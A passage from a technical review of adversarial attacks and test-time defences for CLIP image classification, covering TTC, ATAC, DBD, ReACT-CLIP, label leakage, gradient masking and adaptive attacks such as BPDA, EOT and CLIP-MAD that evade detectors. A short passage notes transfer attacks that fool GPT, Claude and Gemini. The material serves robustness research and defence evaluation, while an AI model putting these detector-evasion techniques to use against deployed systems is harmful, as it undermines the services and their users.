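CLIP may be on a steeper part of its scaling curve. ΔCLIP gained 25 points over FARE on attacked ImageNet with roughly 500 times the computation, or about nine points per tenfold increase, but the two models also differ in data, size and loss. The case that large-scale adversarial training works better than brief fine-tuning is therefore strong, but the case that further scaling will close the remaining gap is much weaker. The small gain from ViT-L to ViT-H and the CIFAR-10 curve both suggest that larger models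 alone won't close it. To predict the effect of more data, researchers would need a series of CLIP encoders that differ only in how many attacked images they trained on.

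## Defences applied at test time, and what happens when the attacker knows them

Training CLIP to resist attacks either takes a lot of compute or lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a large cluster, while TeCoA and FARE needed much less compute but lost accuracy on classes unlike ImageNet's. A test-time defence leaves the weights unchanged and instead alters the picture, the class sentences or the image's vector before CLIP chooses a label, so a developer can add one to an existing system without retraining. Many lower clean accuracy by only a few points, because they are designed to detect attacked images and leave the rest unchanged.

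The published robust accuracy of test-time defences is often far higher than that of adversarial training, but most of these figures come from tests in which the attacker didn't know about the defence. When one team attacked its own defence with full knowledge of it, accuracy on one dataset fell from 99% to 1%.

### Test-time counterattack

Xing and colleagues describe test-time counterattack (TTC) as the first test-time defence for CLIP. It relies on how attacked images respond to random noise, measured by τ, the distance an image's vector moves divided by the vector's original length. The team used the same ratio to measure how sensitive fine-tuned encoders are. With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, the vectors of attacked images move less than those of clean ones, but with much stronger noise they suddenly move a lot. The researchers call this "false stability".

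The proposed explanation for false stability is that PGD follows the pixel directions that change the vector most, and random noise barely points in those directions. This explains why noise seldom undoes an attack, but it doesn't prove that the vector as a whole must move less. The evidence for false stability is therefore mainly the measurements, which are averaged over 100 images from each of 16 datasets.

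TTC handles each image as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, assume that the image is clean and classify it with the noise still on it.
3. If τ is below 0.2, start from the noise and take a few gradient steps that move the vector as far as possible from its original position.
4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight.
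5. Add this average to the image and classify the result.

In the third step, the defender uses PGD to look for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x)\|_2$$

This defence perturbs the attacker's image, using an attack much like the one FARE uses in training. It needs no label and no second network. With the default two steps, the last perturbation gets 87% of the weight.

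TTC's formula contains no information about the correct class, so the counterattack only moves the vector away from its starting point. Su and Balogh (2025) object in *ATAC* that this movement need not lead to the correct class. TTC probably works because the wrong label depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes, which a second perturbation disrupts.

TTC kept an average accuracy of 39.2% on 16 datasets against ten-step PGD at 1/255, compared with 2.7% for undefended CLIP. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. With the counterattack increased to five steps, TTC kept 20.6% accuracy under attack at 4/255 and 56.0% on unaltered images.

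Although the average loss is small, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photos fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. The right number of steps depends on the attacker's budget, which the defender may not know. Xing and colleagues recommend using no more than three steps.

The threshold involves a similar compromise. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 makes TTC counterattack more images, which increased accuracy under attack at 1/255 to 44.5% but cut clean accuracy to 47.8%. Lowering it to 0.1 restored clean accuracy to 61.5% but left accuracy under attack at 18.1%.

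A much simpler defence did nearly as well as TTC at 1/255. It combines CLIP's predictions for nine flipped and cropped views of the image, with no detection or counterattack. Its accuracy was 61.8% on unaltered images and 33.3% under attack, although the latter varied by about four points between runs. Much of TTC's success at this budget may therefore reflect how easily flips and crops disrupt these particular attacks. At 4/255, the simple defence's accuracy under attack was only 7.8%, so TTC had a clearer advantage.

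Other teams have found TTC less reliable, even against attackers who don't account for it. *TTP* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports that false stability detects attacks poorly and that TTC generalises badly to other datasets and encoders. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* attributes TTC's weakness under strong attacks partly to starting the counterattack from the corrupted image. In a 100-step test at 4/255 by Liu and colleagues, whose own defence appears below, TTC kept 27.2% with CLIP ViT-B/32 but only 12.5% with ViT-B/16.

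### Adjusting the sentences or the vector

R-TPT, from 2025, adapts the text prompt to each image. It makes many altered copies of the image and selects those with the most confident CLIP predictions. It then combines these predictions, giving more weight to copies whose vectors have close neighbours, on the assumption that isolated vectors are less reliable. Under the 100-step attack at 4/255, its accuracy with ViT-B/16 on ten datasets was 43.2%.

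*TAPT* (2024) learns prompts for both the image and text encoders, starting from prompts already tuned on ImageNet. For each new image, it adjusts them to make CLIP's predictions for several views more confident and to bring the image's features closer to a reference distribution. The paper reports gains of 36.6% for ViT-B/16 and 38.0% for ViT-B/32 under AutoAttack on 11 datasets.

ATAC changes the image's vector directly. It flips the picture, rotates it by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction, and measures how each change shifts the vector. The five shifts point in scattered directions for a clean image but tend to point in similar directions for an attacked one, presumably because each alteration partly undoes the attack. If the directions are similar enough, ATAC moves the vector by seven times the average shift. Su and Balogh report 80.9% accuracy at 4/255 on 13 datasets, compared with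 33.1% for R-TPT and 19.7% for TTC. On unaltered images, ATAC averaged 60.2%, compared with 62.6% for undefended CLIP.

These defences replace one long training run with a little extra computation for every image. In Su and Balogh's timings, undefended CLIP took 3.6 seconds to process 1,000 images, ATAC 18 seconds, TTC 21 seconds and R-TPT more than 15 minutes. R-TPT is slow because it optimises a prompt for every image, whereas ATAC only runs the encoder a few more times.

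The choice of dataset can change which defence looks best. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) introduces another test-time method and compares it with R-TPT and TTC. On attacked ImageNet photos, the new method kept 60.7%, R-TPT 60.0% and TTC 35.8%. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, R-TPT kept 82.1%, the new method 53.7% and TTC 18.4%.

### Attacks computed on a different system

Most of the high scores depend on a condition that the tables of results rarely mention. Write f for plain CLIP and D for CLIP with its defence. The usual test computes

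$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

and then checks whether D classifies x′ correctly. An adaptive attacker would put D in the formula instead of f.

The papers state that the attacker does not know the defence. Xing and colleagues give the attacker the model's weights "but not ... the test-time operations made by the end user". Liu and colleagues assume "full access to the vanilla CLIP model, but no knowledge of the defense mechanism". Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, describe their attacker as "oblivious to the test-time defense". They add that the reported results for TTC, R-TPT and four other defences follow the same convention.

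The convention makes comparisons with adversarial fine-tuning unfair. In Xing and colleagues' main table, TTC kept 39.2% accuracy at 1/255 and TeCoA 26.5%, but TeCoA's attacker had the fine-tuned weights, which are the entire defence, while TTC's attacker didn't know about the counterattack. Fine-tuned encoders also score well on the easier test. LLaVA with FARE held up well against adversarial images computed on the original encoder, but much less well against those computed on FARE itself.

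Using a stronger attack doesn't solve the problem if the attacker still aims it at plain CLIP. Many of these papers report results for AutoAttack, which is a strong attack, but running it on the undefended model produces images that fool that model, not necessarily images that would fool the defended system.

ReACT-CLIP adds weak and strong noise to an image and measures how much further the strong noise moves the image's vector. It also checks whether slight changes to the image alter CLIP's prediction. If the two measurements add up to at least 0.7, the defence averages the vectors of ten noisy copies and moves the image's vector past that average. It uses stronger noise in the copies when the first measurement is more suspicious.

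The table gives percentage accuracy on 12 datasets under ten-step PGD, computed on plain CLIP ViT-B/32. AOM also moves the vector past an average of noisy copies, but it uses fixed settings and does this for every image. Defend-CLIP makes the same correction only when an image looks suspicious.

| Defence | Unaltered | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
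| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 13.3 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 10.6 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.8 |

ReACT-CLIP is slightly more accurate at 4/255 than at 1/255. True worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attacker allowed to change pixels by 4/255 can also submit the image made at 1/255. Malik and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to detect. Their detector recognised 93.2% of attacked images at 1/255 and all of them at 16/255. An attacker who knew this would choose the smaller change, or search for a large one that the detector misses. The flat row in the table therefore shows that larger standard attacks are easier to detect, but it doesn't establish robustness to a budget of 16/255.

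### Accuracy above clean accuracy

On the country dataset in Su and Balogh's tests, CLIP has to identify which of 211 countries a photo comes from. With ATAC, it gets 16.5% of unaltered photos right and 65.6% of attacked ones. The second figure does not measure robustness, because withstanding an attack would not make CLIP more accurate than it is on unaltered photos.

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy if it describes the worst case, because the budget allows the attacker to change nothing. For every image,

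$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[D(x + \delta) = y] \;\le\; \mathbf{1}[D(x) = y]$$

where **1** is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Averaging over all images gives the same inequality for accuracy. A higher score under attack means that the attacker would have done more damage by leaving the images alone.

The most extreme example is DBD (Directional Bias-guided Defense), from Liu and colleagues' *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*. With CLIP ViT-B/16, DBD scored 67.8% on unaltered images from ten datasets and 93.8% on the same images after a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, it scored 52.1% without an attack and 98.9% with one.

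DBD works much like ATAC but with more alterations. It makes 31 copies of the image by cropping, flipping, blurring, compressing and adding noise, and keeps the 16 vectors for which CLIP's prediction is most confident. With f₀ for the original vector and f₁ to f₁₆ for the ones it keeps, it computes the average shift and how well the individual shifts agree with it:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} (f_i - f_0), \qquad S = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \cos(f_i - f_0,\, \bar{d})$$

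If the agreement S is above 0.8, DBD treats the image as attacked and classifies the vector f₀ + 2.5 d̄, which lies well beyond the average of the copies. Otherwise, it classifies the average itself, f₀ + d̄.

Defended accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy because researchers use the correct label to compute the attack, which leaves information about that label in the test image. PGD raises the loss for the correct label, so it moves the vector away from the correct class, even for images that CLIP already gets wrong. The altered copies reveal the direction of that movement, and a large enough step in the opposite direction takes the vector into the correct class, where it may not have been before the attack.

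Liu and colleagues' results support this explanation. Of the flower photos that CLIP misclassified before the attack, 93.1% were classified correctly after both the attack and DBD were applied. Without an attack, DBD raised accuracy on flowers only from 73.0% to 73.6%, so it can hardly have recognised those flowers by itself.

They also repeated the attack using CLIP's own predictions instead of the correct labels, so an image that CLIP misclassifies carries information about the wrong class. DBD's accuracy on six datasets fell to 66.8%, just below undefended CLIP's 67.5% on unaltered images. Under AutoAttack, DBD's accuracy on the same six datasets was 69.8%, compared with about 92% under PGD with the correct labels. Most of that difference is probably because AutoAttack's gradient attacks normally skip images that the model already gets wrong.

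Liu and colleagues rightly present the surplus as an insight into how attacks encode the correct class. But a real attacker could leak the correct label only by knowing it, and would then have no reason to attack an image that CLIP already misclassifies.

Malik and colleagues call the problem label leakage and measured it for AOM and Defend-CLIP. They took images that plain CLIP misclassifies, attacked them, applied the correction and counted how many were then classified correctly. At the most aggressive settings, about two thirds were, or tens of thousands of images across 12 datasets. Without the attack, the same correction fixed almost none of these images. The attack was the only difference between the two runs, so this is very good evidence that it supplied the label.

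Leakage raised apparent accuracy to as much as 85.3% at the largest perturbation budget, 16/255, although the classifier gets only 66.5% of unaltered images right. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, leakage inflated accuracy by only 3.7 points at 1/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255.

Their remedy is to attack only the images that plain CLIP classifies correctly, and the table above uses this rule. Even so, AOM scored 55.9% at 1/255 and only 50.6% on unaltered images, because it corrects every image and the correction works better on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Labels leaking from misclassified images can't explain the gap, since the rule excludes attacks on those images. AOM's true robust accuracy still can't be above 50.6%, so comparing robust accuracy with clean accuracy is still a useful check after the leak is fixed.

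Removing leakage doesn't make a test adaptive. DBD's 66.8% contains no surplus, but the attacker still computed those images without considering DBD.

### When the gradient is useless

Attackers often struggle to include the defence in their optimisation. Gradient attacks work only if the gradient shows which small changes will increase the loss, and many defences contain steps that make the gradient zero, random or hard to compute. Researchers call this gradient masking. It makes a naive attack fail even though images that fool the model still exist, so the model appears robust.

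Rounding is the simplest example. One of DBD's alterations reduces each colour from 256 levels to 8. If it rounds down, pixel values of 120 and 121 both become 96, so changing one to the other has no effect and the gradient there is zero. But raising 126 to 128 changes the result from 96 to 128. An attack that follows the true gradient gets no information about such jumps.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2018 paper whose definition of an adaptive attack appeared earlier, introduced a way around this. The attacker runs the defence normally to compute the loss, but replaces the awkward step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The method's name is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). With g for the awkward step, the simplest version uses

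$$g(x) \approx x \quad \Rightarrow \quad \nabla_x L(f(g(x))) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z))\,\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The attacker computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it usually points in a helpful direction because the output of rounding, blurring or compression resembles the input. That makes it much more useful than the zero gradient that rounding itself gives.

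Randomness needs a different solution. TTC draws new noise for every image, and DBD uses new crops. A gradient computed for one draw may not suit the next, so the attacker averages over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(D_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(D_{r_k}(x), y)$$

Here r is the random choices and K is the number of draws. This method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), finds a change that works for most draws instead of just one. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of K, so 100 draws reduce it to about a tenth of the error from a single draw. Computation grows in proportion to K, which can lead to attacks that use too few draws and make a random defence look stronger than it is.

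To attack defences that run their own optimisation, such as TTC and R-TPT, an attacker also has to work out how a change to the input alters the result of several gradient steps. Computing this exactly takes a lot of memory, but the attacker can approximate it by considering fewer steps.

### Attacks on the whole defended system

Xing and colleagues sketch an attack of this kind in their appendix. It replaces the whole counterattack with a single step, where δ₀ is the random starting noise and η the step size:

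$$x + \delta^*(x) \;\approx\; x + \delta_0 + \eta\, \nabla_\delta \big\|\phi(x + \delta_0) - \phi(x)\big\|_2$$

The attacker puts this expression into the classification loss and runs PGD as usual, and the resulting image should stay misclassified after the counterattack. Xing and colleagues write that such an attack may break TTC, and cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks got past test-time defences for ordinary classifiers. The appendix gives the formula but no results.

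An attacker could also take the simpler approach of finding an image that fools CLIP and has a τ as high as a clean image's. This would be enough because TTC adds only random noise to an image when τ is at least 0.2, and random noise alone barely helps. In the same paper, it left CLIP with 3.9% accuracy at 1/255 and 0.1% at 4/255. Ordinary PGD doesn't search for adversarial images with a high τ, so their absence from the standard tests doesn't mean that they are rare.

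Liu and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on DBD that combined BPDA and EOT. The next table shows accuracy in per cent on Caltech101, with CLIP ViT-B/16 and 100-step PGD at 4/255.

| How the attacker made the images | Undefended CLIP | CLIP with DBD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.2 | 94.8 |
| Attack on plain CLIP, using correct labels | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| Attack on plain CLIP, using CLIP's own predictions | 1.7 | 94.1 |
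| Attack through the whole defence | 81.1 | 1.3 |

Guessing among Caltech101's 100 classes would score about 1%, so the defence failed almost completely once the attacker included it in the attack. The attack at 1/255 was weaker, using only ten steps against the smaller CLIP ResNet-50, and DBD's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 50.8%. More steps might push accuracy considerably below 50.8%.

Undefended CLIP classified 81.1% of the images in the last row correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack overfitted to the defence. An attacker who was unsure whether the defence was running could optimise an image to fool CLIP both with and without it. This is harder, and they didn't test it.

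The team also argues that the adaptive attack remains detectable. The average agreement S was 0.89, and about 81% of the attacked images exceeded the threshold of 0.8. A service could reject such images instead of trying to correct them. But the attack was designed only to produce a wrong label, not to keep S low. An attacker facing a service that rejected suspicious images would add a penalty for high S. Even without this penalty, about 19% of the attacked images did not exceed the threshold and would have been accepted.

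Su and Balogh report that ATAC "achieves nontrivial robustness even against adaptive attacks" and beats other test-time defences in that setting. This claim is much more modest than the reported 80.9% at 4/255. TAPT's paper reports gains against white-box attacks, but a white-box attack doesn't necessarily compute gradients through the prompt tuning.

### CLIP-MAD and the shared assumption

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) examined six recent test-time defences for CLIP. It found that basic adaptive attacks defeat all six and that their reported robustness is "substantially overestimated". This is more informative than breaking a single defence, because the paper traces the failures to an assumption the methods share.

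Each of the six defences takes a measurement that supposedly separates clean images from attacked ones, then uses the result to keep or change CLIP's original prediction. TTC measures how far noise moves the vector, ATAC and DBD measure whether shifts agree, and ReACT-CLIP combines two measurements. In every case, the developers observed a difference between clean images and those from standard attacks, then assumed that it would hold for attacked images in general.

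Standard attacks produce only a small part of the images that fool CLIP. PGD looks for a high loss and ignores everything else, so its images share features that have nothing to do with fooling the model. An attacker who knows the measurement can search for images without those features. For a defence that intervenes when a measurement m exceeds a threshold c, a simple attack of this kind would maximise

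$$L(f(x'), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; m(x') - c\big)$$

where λ sets how strongly the attack avoids detection. If the attacker succeeds in both aims, the defence leaves CLIP's prediction alone, and that prediction is wrong.

The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), exploits this weakness. It widens the range of attacked images without computing full gradients through the defence, which would take a lot of computation for methods that optimise a prompt or a counterattack. Researchers can also combine it with existing attacks to strengthen them. Across 13 datasets, CLIP-MAD markedly reduced the robustness of diverse test-time defences.

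Developers can't easily remove the measurement that identifies suspicious images, because it protects accuracy on clean ones. AOM and Defend-CLIP make the same correction, but AOM applies it to every image and scores 50.6% on clean images, whereas Defend-CLIP applies it only to images that look suspicious and scores 62.7%. ReACT-CLIP keeps its clean accuracy near that of undefended CLIP by leaving about 95% of correctly classified clean images uncorrected, but it also leaves attacked images uncorrected if they resemble those clean images.

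Correcting every image wouldn't necessarily stop an adaptive attacker. In Liu and colleagues' test, most of the images had high agreement scores, so DBD applied its large correction, but the attack had redirected that correction away from the right class. An attacker can therefore defeat this type of defence by either avoiding its correction or misdirecting it.

Combining several measurements would make the attacker's search harder, since one image would have to pass every check. Adding a second measurement raised ReACT-CLIP's detection of ordinary attacks at 1/255 from 85.2% to 93.2%. It is unknown how much the second measurement would hinder an attacker who knew about both, and the history of defences in this field gives little reason for optimism.

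### When the attacker may not know

Liu and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that CLIP's weights are public, while companies usually keep their test-time defences private. Malik and colleagues make a similar argument. Someone who downloads CLIP and computes an attack may not know what a particular service does to incoming images.

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker with no particular target doesn't know the defence. Someone who posts altered photos to disrupt any system that uses CLIP can't tailor them to every possible defence. A test-time defence could remove much of the effect of such images with a small loss of accuracy on clean images. Tests with attackers who don't know the defence are appropriate for this case, provided that they prevent label leakage.

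The assumption that an attacker doesn't know the defence is much weaker when the attacker wants to break a specific service. Xing, Liu and Malik's teams have all published their code, so an attacker can guess which methods a company might use and test an image against several of them. Employees may also leak the details. A defence that works only while it is secret is harder to replace than a stolen password, because someone has to devise a new method.

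Attackers may not need to know which defence is in use. If a service returns scores with its labels, a query-based method such as Square Attack can search for an adversarial image using only those outputs. Every query passes through the defence, so the search adapts to it automatically, and keeping the defence secret does not hinder the attack. Random noise and limits on the number of queries make it harder.

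Existing transfer attacks may also evade test-time defences without being designed to. The methods that fool GPT, Claude and Gemini optimise an image over random crops and, in some cases, colour changes, so that it still works after alteration. Test-time defences look for images whose vectors shift consistently under cropping, rotation or compression. The vector of an image built to survive such alterations may shift less, making the image harder to distinguish from a clean one.

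A developer could add a test-time defence to a fine-tuned encoder, so that some protection remains if attackers learn about the defence. Adding TTC to Xing and colleagues' version of FARE raised accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9% against an attacker who had FARE's weights but ignored TTC. An adaptive attacker might still push the combination's accuracy below 20.0%. TTC's counterattack changes the image by up to 4/255, four times the attacker's budget in that test, and the attacker could try to turn those changes against the encoder. The developer would have to attack the combination as a whole to measure how much protection remains.
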